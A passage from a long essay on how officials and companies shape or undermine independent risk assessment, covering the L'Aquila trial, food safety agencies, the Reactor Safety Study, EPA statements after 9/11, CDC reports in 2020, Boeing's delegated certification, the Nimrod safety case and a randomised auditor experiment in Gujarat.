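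De Bernardinis did not go to prison because his sentence was suspended. His conviction covered 29 deaths according to Blitz Quotidiano, while another press account gives 13. Either figure is a small share of the 309 deaths, because the prosecution had to show for each victim that the reassurance had changed what that person did. Courts kept returning to this problem, and one later ruling described sleeping indoors that night as incautious. Il Sussidiario's *SENTENZA CHOC TERREMOTO L’AQUILA*, a comment on that ruling, argued that De Bernardinis's conviction did not prove that his words had persuaded particular students to stay in, and asked why their buildings were so weak.

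Bertolaso stood trial separately. A court acquitted him in 2016 and found nothing criminal in the phone call, the news agency AGI (2016) reported. The courts punished the man who spoke to the cameras but not the man who planned a meeting to reassure the public. This may be right under criminal law, which requires a link between one person's act and a particular death, but the outcome gives the next panel little protection, because an official can still call a meeting of scientists to calm people.

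The appeal court's division of labour also lets scientists keep quiet when an official misrepresents their science, because they answer only for the science itself. The L'Aquila panel issued no public correction between the interview and the earthquake. After the appeal, one of the acquitted scientists said that others had used him and his colleagues and that he would not have reassured people. He was free to say so in 2009, but he had no duty to speak and no established way of doing so.

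### Agencies with a right to publish

Britain set up the Food Standards Agency in April 2000, six months before Phillips reported. By law its main objective is to protect public health and consumers' other interests in relation to food. It answers to Parliament through health ministers instead of the agriculture ministry, and it may publish its advice to ministers. If a minister quoted only the reassuring part of an assessment, the agency could publish the rest. The trade publication Just Food credited the agency in its early days with giving the straightforward advice that had been missing during the BSE crisis.

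Britain's Food Standards Agency estimates dangers, recommends what to do about them and enforces many of the rules, so it does not separate risk assessment from risk management. Parliament removed one conflict of interest when it took food safety away from the department that promoted farming. But an agency with both jobs may still skew an estimate to justify a ban it has recommended, or to defend an earlier decision to do nothing.

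The European Union went further in 2002 when it created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). EFSA's scientists assess risks, while the European Commission and member governments decide what to do about them. The founding law requires EFSA to publish its scientific opinions, including any minority views. EFSA can also take up questions that nobody has asked it and communicate with the public on its own initiative. Under such rules, an official who wants a reassuring answer can't avoid an opinion by not requesting one or by withholding it.

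Germany created its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) in the same year. German officials had described the country's cattle as free of BSE until a case turned up in November 2000, and two ministers resigned within weeks. The BfR assesses risks and informs the public about them, while a separate federal office manages them. The BfR falls under the agriculture ministry, which provides much of its money, but the law bars the ministry from telling it what to conclude. This formal safeguard is stronger than any Southwood's group had, though it would not stop scientists from guessing what a ministry would accept.

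A right to publish works only if the assessors use it in time. British ministers misquoted Southwood for seven years, which left plenty of time for a correction, but the assessors at L'Aquila had six days before the earthquake. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, which the Italian government assembled after the disaster, recommended giving the public regular updates on the chance of earthquakes. If people can see the figure every week, officials have less need for a special meeting and less opportunity to decide its message in advance.

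### The argument against separate bodies

Americans had argued about separating risk assessment from rule-making years before BSE. In the early 1980s, industry groups suspected that regulators exaggerated the risks of chemicals to justify regulation. They wanted a central panel of scientists to assess those risks, leaving regulatory agencies to write the rules. Congress arranged for the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study the idea.

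In *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), the council's committee opposed moving risk assessment and risk management into separate organisations, but it wanted agencies to keep the two clearly distinct in concept.

Its main reason was that an assessment contains choices that science alone can't settle. Suppose rats develop tumours after large doses of a chemical, and people drink traces of it in their water. Scientists can assume that the danger shrinks in proportion to the dose, or that it vanishes below some threshold. If the data fit both assumptions, an assessor who prefers the first because it is safer is making a policy choice. Moving the assessor to another organisation doesn't remove that choice, and may hide it by making the result look like pure science.

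The committee also worried that assessors who work elsewhere might be slow and less useful to regulators, who need to ask new questions as they consider new options. It recommended that agencies write down, before individual cases arose, how they would handle gaps in the evidence. It also recommended that they have outside scientists review important assessments and publish a written assessment before making a decision.

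BSE supports part of this argument. Southwood's group sat outside the ministry, which made it more useful for ministers to quote but did not help the public understand the risk better. Even without a new agency, written rules for handling gaps in evidence might have forced someone to explain why the scrapie comparison justified protecting babies but not older children. At L'Aquila, a published assessment, which also required no new agency, would have let residents compare the experts' words with the interview.

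But the committee's remedies assume that an agency will apply them to itself. The Ministry of Agriculture could have published a full explanation of the uncertainty at any time, and it had reasons not to. *Reflections on the L’Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (2018) likewise concludes from the trial documents that Italian authorities governed disasters inadequately, which a clearer definition of assessment would not have fixed. A separate body helps most when the managing organisation has a strong interest in one answer. When that interest is weak, the delay and loss of contact may outweigh the benefits of separation.

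EFSA's founders accepted some of the American argument. The Commission and EFSA discuss the terms of a question before the scientists start work. This makes a useless answer less likely, but it also gives the risk managers early influence over the result.

### EFSA and the food industry

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) was separate from the people who make the rules, but it still had ties to the food industry. Diána Bánáti chaired its management board while sitting on the board of the European branch of the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body funded largely by food and chemical companies. She gave up the institute post after criticism in 2010, and left EFSA in 2012 to become the branch's executive director. That year the European Parliament delayed its approval of EFSA's accounts, partly over conflicts of interest. The European Court of Auditors then examined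 four EU agencies, including EFSA, and found that none managed such conflicts adequately, although it considered EFSA's rules among the more advanced.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 59% of the scientists on EFSA's expert panels had direct or indirect links to industry in 2013, and 46% did in 2017. The group used a broader definition of a conflict than EFSA did. Its percentages don't distinguish a grant from a company that makes an additive under review from an old consultancy on an unrelated product, although the grant matters more. They also don't show whether experts with ties gave more lenient opinions than their colleagues. Testing that would require the experts' individual judgements.

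EFSA's defenders say that governments encourage university scientists to work with companies, so a ban on all ties would exclude many of the people who know the subject best. CERN had similar difficulty finding particle physicists with no connection to it. EFSA partly addresses the problem with "hearing experts", who can answer a panel's questions but take no part in writing or adopting its opinion. In 2017 it tightened its rules to cover experts' financial interests over the previous two years, but campaigners wanted a longer period and broader exclusions.

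Companies influence the evidence as well as the experts. A firm that wants approval for a new additive normally pays for the safety studies that EFSA's panel reviews. Before March 2021, a firm could commission three studies and submit only the two most favourable. An EU law that took effect that month requires companies to notify EFSA when they commission a study for an application, so EFSA can ask about any study that is missing from the application. EFSA must also publish the studies it receives, apart from confidential details, so outside scientists can check them before a product is approved.

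## Who controls the summary and the press release

European law requires EFSA to publish the studies behind a new additive, but few shoppers will read them, so whoever controls the summary and the press release can change what the public believes without altering the assessment.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Its 1957 study, WASH-740, had estimated that a very bad reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, and nobody could say with confidence how unlikely such an accident was. The commission updated the study in the 1960s, estimated even worse consequences, and kept the update unpublished for years.

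In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probabilities too. His team broke each possible accident into a chain of smaller failures, such as a pump not starting or an operator making a mistake. They estimated how often each failure happens and combined the figures.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that the commission's general manager hoped the new study would bury WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey, a passionate supporter of nuclear power, added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones, which later became the executive summary. The commission had therefore chosen its main public message before Rasmussen's team had finished the estimates.

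The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had just taken over nuclear regulation, published the final version of its *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in 1975. The study's summary put the yearly chance of a person living near a plant being killed by a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. With 100 reactors running, an accident that killed 1,000 people was supposedly about as likely as a meteorite that did the same.

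The summary's charts counted only people who would die soon after an accident. According to a footnote, nobody had figures for the long-term effects of fires or dam failures, so counting only early deaths kept the comparison consistent. This left out deaths from cancers caused by radiation, which can occur many years after an accident.

Other figures in the summary show how much this mattered. The chance of an accident with ten or more early deaths was about 1 in 3 million per reactor per year, so an accident with a chance of 1 in a million should cause fewer than ten. Yet the summary's estimate for that accident was about 170 extra cancers a year at first, with most cases spread over a few decades, so an accident that hardly showed on the charts could give thousands of people cancer.

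A patient reader could also find the estimated chance of a reactor core melting, which was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors that is 1 in 200 per year, or about a 14% chance of at least one melted core in 30 years. The team expected most such accidents to hurt almost nobody outside the plant, but a 14% chance still gives a very different impression from a comparison with meteorites.

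### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study, particularly its summary. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis. They included Frank von Hippel, a critic of nuclear power, and someone from the electricity industry's research institute.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method of the study they reviewed and called the study a substantial advance. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it understated the uncertainty. They found that its executive summary had a "soothing tone" and described the study poorly. They thought the summary was really a message to the public comparing nuclear power with other dangers, and that the commission should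 have published any such message separately.

Reviewers of the 1974 draft often asked the team to label the deaths in the summary's charts "early fatalities". The team did not, and Lewis and colleagues called this egregious. One company told them that 34 of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft remained in the final version.

The public message was misleading partly because of the summary, but the technical report also contained errors. Rasmussen's team wrote that if contaminated groundwater reached a fairly small river, the level of radioactive strontium would stay well below the legal limit. Lewis and colleagues redid the calculation with the team's own numbers and got a level ten times the limit.

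In 1975 the commission's press release called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". In January 1979, after the summary had circulated for more than three years, the commission withdrew its endorsement of it and no longer regarded the study's overall figure for accident risk as reliable. The chairman reported this to Congress and enclosed the new policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). The commission also ordered staff to include a copy of the Lewis review whenever they sent out the summary.

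According to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a senior official later recalled that the withdrawal had a "chilling effect" on the staff, who became wary of the study's methods. Yet Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks that had worried regulators. Two months after the withdrawal, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The summary had emphasised the study's weakest result, its estimate of the overall risk, and the loss of confidence in that estimate also hurt the useful findings.

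### The air in Lower Manhattan

On 11 September 2001 the collapse of the World Trade Center covered Lower Manhattan in dust containing asbestos, lead, glass fibres and concrete. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested the air and told the public the results. Offices in the financial district were due to reopen on Monday 17 September.

The EPA's inspector general investigates the agency from inside but is legally protected from its managers. *EPA's Response to the World Trade Center Collapse* (2003), a report by the EPA Office of Inspector General, found that the White House had influenced the agency's press releases after the September 2001 attack. For three or four weeks after the attack, the EPA could not issue a press release without approval from an official at the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president. The EPA made every change he suggested to a draft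 dated 14 September, which it issued two days later.

| Subject | Draft | Issued version |
|---|---|---|
| Dust on Water Street | "higher levels of asbestos in EPA tests" | Air quality "is not a cause for public concern" |
| Seven dust samples | Asbestos from 2.1% to 3.3%, against a 1% definition of asbestos material | The same figures, now "slightly above the 1 percent trigger" |
| People going back to offices near Water Street | A concern for these workers | Deleted |

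A sample with 3.3% asbestos has more than three times the trigger level, so "slightly" was a poor description. In the first row, the subject changes from dust on the ground to air in the street. Both statements could be true, but someone about to sweep a dusty office needed to know about the dust.

An earlier release, of 13 September, went through a similar change. According to a Democracy Now! broadcast, the draft had read "Even at low levels E.P.A. considers asbestos hazardous in this situation". The public was told that short exposure at low levels was "unlikely to cause significant health effects".

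On 18 September Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the EPA, announced that the air was safe to breathe. EPA officials later told the inspector general's staff that she had meant only the long-term effects of asbestos in outdoor air on healthy adults, not on children, the elderly or workers at the site. Of these limits, the agency's releases generally mentioned only the exclusion of site workers.

The EPA did not have the data for a broader claim. It had some results for asbestos, lead, benzene and mercury, but it did not get its first air results for dioxin until 28 September, or for fine particles until 4 October. Clogged filters had made 24 of the 69 air samples for asbestos unreadable. More than a quarter of the dust samples were above 1% asbestos, and the 1% figure was the smallest amount that one type of microscope could measure, not a safe level.

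The EPA could have said that the dust contained asbestos, that it did not yet know about several other pollutants, and that people should avoid breathing the dust while cleaning. The agency thought residents should hire professional cleaners. Its head of communications said that a press release had included this advice until the White House official removed it. A later survey indicated that most residents had not cleaned their homes as recommended.

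Whitman's claim may have been roughly right about the air outdoors. In a draft study more than a year later, EPA scientists concluded that outdoor air was unlikely to have harmed the general public after the first few days. But the agency didn't know that on 18 September, and the draft study did not settle whether dust indoors was harmful.

### Defences of the White House's role

According to the Associated Press' *White House influenced EPA post-9/11 air quality reports*, the president's environmental adviser defended the White House's involvement on national security grounds. There is a reasonable case for having one office clear all statements in an emergency, because contradictory advice can be dangerous too. That justifies coordination, but it is harder to see how security required removing advice on cleaning.

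The EPA's acting head objected that the inspector general had focused too much on press releases, when the agency had also held public meetings and posted its test results online. The inspector general's staff agreed that they had found no attempt to hide data. A resident could have looked up the asbestos readings, but to interpret them would have needed to know that the 1% level was not a health standard.

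Republican Senate staff working for the committee chairman, James Inhofe, disagreed with the inspector general and found that neither the EPA nor the White House had acted inappropriately, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Committee Report Finds No EPA Fault After 9/11* (2003). Inhofe belonged to the president's party and had called a request for a hearing "strictly political", so he was hardly neutral. But his staff had the advantage of interviewing the head of the Council on Environmental Quality, as the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Report on the Oversight Investigation of the EPA’s Response* (2003) records, whereas the council's officials had declined to meet the inspector general. The dispute was over whether the edits were proper, and the surviving draft still shows what was changed.

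### The weekly reports of 2020

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes its findings in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, which doctors and health officials read for news of outbreaks. In 2020, an election year, its findings on COVID-19 often conflicted with President Trump's statements about the pandemic.

Michael Caputo, a political appointee, ran public affairs at the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department. He and his adviser Paul Alexander spent months trying to influence or block the CDC's reports, according to Clyburn (2020), a letter from the Democratic congressman who led a House investigation. Alonso-Zaldivar wrote in *House panel alleges Trump officials attacked CDC reports about coronavirus spread* that political appointees tried to block or change more than a dozen reports. Alexander called one forthcoming report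 "garbage" in an email that the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published in 2022. He also wanted CDC officials fired.

In August 2020 Alexander sent an email demanding that the CDC alter or withdraw reports, but he did not get everything he asked for. The CDC's director, Robert Redfield, said he had told staff to ignore the email, and the weekly report continued to appear. According to Clyburn (2021), a senior CDC official told investigators that Alexander's requests were "not typical" and that working with him could have damaged the report's reputation for integrity. The department said the emails had not shaped its policy.

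The pressure had some effect, though. The CDC changed the report's editorial process after the health secretary, Alex Azar, warned it to "get in line", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Trump’s CDC changed coronavirus reports under political pressure, U.S. House panel finds*. Clyburn also accused Redfield of delaying a report on an outbreak among children in Georgia while the White House was pressing schools to reopen, according to GBH's *House Oversight Committee Chair Testimony Points to Political Interference at CDC* (2020). The CDC published that report at the end of July, but even a few days' delay can matter when school boards are deciding whether to open in August.

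In an interview that Clyburn (2020) described in a separate letter, the report's editor, Charlotte Kent, testified that she was told to delete Alexander's August email and understood that the instruction came from Redfield. The department replied that the email still existed in an archive. Democrats led this inquiry into a Republican administration, so the emails and testimony deserve more weight than the Democrats' commentary. On that evidence, the appointees had more success influencing timing and procedure than the scientific findings.

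### Where the safeguards fail

Letting the assessors approve the summary is an obvious safeguard. It would have helped in 2001, when the people who edited the press releases had not run the tests. It would probably not have helped with WASH-1400, since Rasmussen's own team had refused to relabel the charts. Assessors can also be proud of a result or want their sponsor to like it. A stronger rule would give an outside reviewer both the summary and the full report to check whether the main uncertainties appear in both. This review has to happen before publication, because a correction three years later reaches few of the original readers.

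A fixed publication date makes a delay visible, so an official who holds back a report has to explain why. But an editor of a weekly journal can move an awkward article to the next issue without outsiders noticing, so each article needs its own fixed date. A fixed date also doesn't protect the publisher afterwards. In August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics released weak employment figures on schedule, and President Trump dismissed its head the same day. Emergencies are harder still, because nobody can set a publication date in advance for the first air test after a building collapses.

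Assessors with a right to publish can correct a minister or a press office. Southwood's group on BSE did not use this power, and companies now dispute it with outside evaluators of AI. But the EPA published its data and the public still got the wrong impression, so the right has to include publishing the assessors' explanation in plain language. The assessors also have to be willing to contradict their own agency in public.

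A record of edits lets an investigator see who changed what. The inspector general's staff found drafts for only two of the EPA's releases, and few other written records of how the agency had prepared them. EPA, White House and workplace-safety officials had discussed the wording in conference calls. Requiring every change to be in writing, with a name and a reason, would make officials more careful. But they could still phone the author to suggest a softer draft, or the author could guess what they want, and the record would show no edit. Records also come too late to help the first people who read a release. The inspector general's report appeared almost two years after people had gone back to their offices.

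Many US agencies also have a scientific-integrity officer, who handles complaints that someone has distorted or suppressed research. In 2009 President Obama told agencies that political officials should not alter scientific findings, and most large agencies then wrote scientific-integrity policies. President Biden strengthened these in 2021 and required agencies to appoint officials to enforce them.

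In September 2019 President Trump said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and the local weather office corrected him. Its parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, issued an unsigned statement criticising the correction. An outside panel found that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated its integrity policy, one of the older ones. The finding carried no penalty. Jacobs kept his job, and in 2025 the Senate confirmed him as head of the agency. An integrity officer also has no authority over the White House, where the edits of 2001 came from.

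### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It requires agencies to use science that is, among other things, reproducible, open about error and uncertainty, free of conflicts of interest and subject to unbiased peer review. They must also publish the data and models behind important decisions where the law allows. Until agencies write new integrity policies, they must follow the ones in force on 19 January 2021, the day before Biden took office.

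The administration's main reason was a loss of public trust. The order cites experiments that other scientists could not repeat, and cases in which the administration accuses agencies of misusing science. In one, the CDC accepted suggestions from a teachers' union for its 2021 guidance on reopening schools. In another, a fisheries agency used worst-case assumptions about whales to restrict lobster fishing, and a court ruled against the agency. The complaint about the CDC resembles the one about the EPA in 2001, that an interested party had helped to write public health advice.

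Few scientists object to the order's principles, but thousands of people signed an open letter against it because of who enforces them. The head of each agency assigns alleged violations to a senior appointee, who can correct the agency's scientific information and refer staff for discipline. Critics fear that an appointee who dislikes a finding could call it too uncertain or not reproducible. Some important evidence is hard to reproduce because it comes from events that researchers can't repeat, such as oil spills and pandemics.

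Whitman's statement that the air was safe would have broken the order's rule on uncertainty, but under the order's procedure, a complaint about it would have gone to an appointee she had chosen. The same rule could be used against a scientist who warned about asbestos before all the results were in. Supporters of the order can fairly reply that career scientists have biases too, and that voters can at least remove a president. That is a good argument for letting appointees make decisions, but a weaker one for letting them judge the evidence.

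The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, and the National Institutes of Health and other agencies published their plans that August. Much of the guidance and plans concerns how scientists do research, including support for repeating earlier studies, and has little to do with press releases.

A dispute at the Department of Energy shows the limits of internal enforcement. In July 2025 the department published a report that played down the dangers of climate change. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had picked the five scientists who wrote it. More than 85 climate scientists replied that it misrepresented the research. Under the order, an appointee in Wright's own department would have handled any bias complaint. Opponents instead sued under an older law that requires advisory committees to have balanced membership and open meetings. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that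 the department had broken that law.

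## Reviewers who are employed or paid by the company they check

An energy secretary can choose scientists who agree with him to write a climate report. A company that picks its own safety reviewers can also choose people who agree with it, and it can promote them, dismiss them or offer them another contract. Regulators often accept this because they lack the company's expertise. Such reviews failed in the certification of an American passenger jet and in the safety case for a British military aircraft. In India, economists tested a way to make reviewers more honest.

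### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of a new aircraft model before airlines can fly it in the United States, and every finished aircraft then needs its own certificate. Congress has allowed the government to delegate parts of this work since the 1920s, and a 2005 rule made it easier to delegate to whole organisations. Boeing received authority to certify some of its own work in 2009. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, nearly all manufacturers do the same.

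Suppose a Boeing team designs a new cargo door latch, tests it and argues that it meets the FAA's rules. Another Boeing employee, called a unit member, then decides on the FAA's behalf whether it does. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, finished in February 2024, explains that unit members are legally distinct from Boeing when they make such decisions and must act independently of it. Boeing must give them enough authority and protect them from interference and conflicting duties. Boeing has more than 1,000 unit members. The FAA oversees their work, but Boeing sets their pay.

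The main argument for delegation is expertise. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing that favours delegation, gives figures of roughly 400 FAA certification engineers and at least 40,000 Boeing engineers. If these figures are even roughly right, the FAA could not repeat all of Boeing's analysis. A reviewer who works for Boeing can also ask the designers in person about a strange test result.

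### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and on two flights the sensor gave false readings. A Lion Air jet crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines jet crashed six minutes after take-off in March 2019, killing all 157.

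Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the five main factors the committee identified. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had not alerted it to possible safety problems. For example, employees acting for the FAA knew about a 2012 simulator test but did not report it. In that test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the outcome catastrophic.

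FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). A reviewer who objected to a design therefore could not count on the regulator's support.

Boeing had some warning that its reviewers were under pressure. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a survey on undue pressure that Boeing conducted in 2016, during the MAX's certification. Of the employees acting for the FAA who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. These figures don't measure how many employees approved something they should have rejected. The percentages could also be different among all employees acting for the FAA, because those who felt pressure may have been more eager to reply, or more afraid to.

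### New reporting lines at Boeing

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act banned supervisors at makers of large jets from interfering with unit members' work for the FAA, and required the FAA to approve each new unit member. Under the act, the FAA also had to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, with a code of ethics that puts safety first. The act also mandated the expert review of Boeing that ended in 2024.

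The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. Its members came from NASA, labour unions, airlines and other organisations, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. The act also required the panel to include FAA employees, one of whom managed the FAA office that oversees Boeing. Some interviewees said that Boeing's legal staff had briefed them beforehand. The panel criticised both Boeing and the FAA, although these ties might have led it to be lenient towards either.

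In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from the company's design engineers and business divisions. The panel found that this reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but left some open, particularly through salaries and the rankings used in furloughs. Some engineers officially had a new supervisor but still reported to the old one. Company supervisors, who influenced engineers' pay and careers, also took part in the yearly audits of the engineers' work for the FAA. Some unit members said their assignments were changed without their request after concerns about interference arose.

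FAA staff described to the panel cases in which Boeing and FAA managers reached agreements that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. Moving unit members to another part of Boeing does not prevent such agreements. Boeing gave the panel no measurements of how well its protections for unit members worked. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

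### Taking turns to certify

After the crashes, the FAA took back from Boeing the task of issuing final airworthiness certificates, for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. View from the Wing reports that FAA officials tried to return the task to Boeing in August 2023, and that the transport department's inspector general found they had no objective criteria for doing so. For the 787, the officials had relied on only three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, and Boeing did not get the task back that year.

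From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternate weeks. Over the next eight months, the FAA found that production quality was comparable whether it or Boeing issued them, and it returned the task to Boeing from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). The decision covered all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Scripps News, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes*, 2026). The FAA had already renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years in May 2025, and promised to keep inspecting the production line.

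Alternating the reviewers was a better basis for the decision than three inspections, because both sets of inspectors checked aircraft from the same factories. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching, and they may become more lenient now that the FAA no longer does the inspections in alternate weeks. An airworthiness certificate also confirms only that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. The flaw in MCAS was in the approved design, so the eight months of comparison provide little evidence about whether a Boeing employee would now reject a dangerous design.

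### The Nimrod safety case

The reviewers at Boeing were employees. Britain's Ministry of Defence used a separate company as an independent adviser for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, and that company's review failed too.

On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 service personnel on board died. Since September 2002, Ministry of Defence rules had required military aircraft to have a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to the review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, produced the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod project team produced the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case was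 completed in 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*). The safety case contained many errors and missed the main dangers. The Nimrod's serious design flaws had gone unnoticed for years, and Haddon-Cave thought the safety case had been the best opportunity to catch them. He also considered a duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 a missed warning.

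He traced the failure partly to a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise, according to a passage from the review in Bruxelles2 (2009). People who already believe an aircraft is safe tend to treat missing evidence as a gap in the file to fill later, even though it may be a sign of danger. The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed. A flaw with a 2% chance each year of destroying an aircraft somewhere in the fleet would have a 55% chance of causing no loss in that time.

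Haddon-Cave held BAE Systems substantially responsible. Bruxelles2 reports that he found the company had deliberately failed to tell its customer how great the danger was and had made only vague recommendations. An independent adviser could have noticed this by reading BAE Systems' reports closely, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had approved the work without reading them. He gave QinetiQ a share of the responsibility.

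QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems, but its customer was the ministry's project team, which was responsible for the aircraft and needed a finished safety case. If QinetiQ had refused to approve the work, the team would have faced delay and extra cost. Laboratory studies of auditors have found that advisers tend to favour the client they answer to, even when their pay is not under threat. QinetiQ's approval may have been worse than no review, because it gave the project team reason to believe that somebody had checked BAE Systems' work.

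In December 2009 the government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review*, according to a statement by Haddon-Cave (2009). They included a new independent airworthiness authority under a three-star officer, and a system of "duty holders", senior people who are personally responsible for safety. The authority opened in 2010 as the Military Aviation Authority. It is separate from the teams that buy and fly military aircraft but belongs to the same ministry.

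Haddon-Cave also wanted future safety cases to be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. "Home-grown" is a useful warning against relying on outsiders for everything, because a team that pays contractors to write its safety case and others to approve it may never learn how its own aircraft could catch fire. The team can write the safety case itself and still have it checked by someone who doesn't depend on the team for approval or future contracts.

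### Choosing auditors at random in Gujarat

The investigators of the MAX and the Nimrod could not compare those reviews with similar reviews by people chosen and paid by someone else. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues made such a comparison in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution in its wastewater and chimney gases. The regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, about $480 at the time, though auditing a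 typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Plants in the new system had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised, so the plant could not dismiss the auditor or withhold payment.

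Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually about ten days later. Auditors knew their measurements might be repeated but not when. In the second year, an auditor's fee also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

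Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some plants under the old system. Auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The table compares the two systems at that point. The percentages for all pollutants under the new system are calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
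| All pollutants: readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Particulates in chimney gas: auditors' readings just within the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates in chimney gas: repeat measurements just within the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors rarely reported legal readings as illegal, about a third of the readings they reported as legal under the old system were over the limit, compared with one in twelve under the new one. The particulate readings suggest that auditors chose false figures just within the limit so that the plant would look legal but not suspiciously clean. This practice became less common under the new system but did not disappear.

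Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The result therefore does not come from better auditors volunteering for the new system.

### Did the plants pollute less?

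About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. For pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, so honest reports reduced pollution only where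 the regulator was likely to act on them.

The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine, because the same plants had broken the limits before. They tentatively estimated that the new system's benefits were $7,300 per plant and its costs $1,300.

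### Which part of the reform worked?

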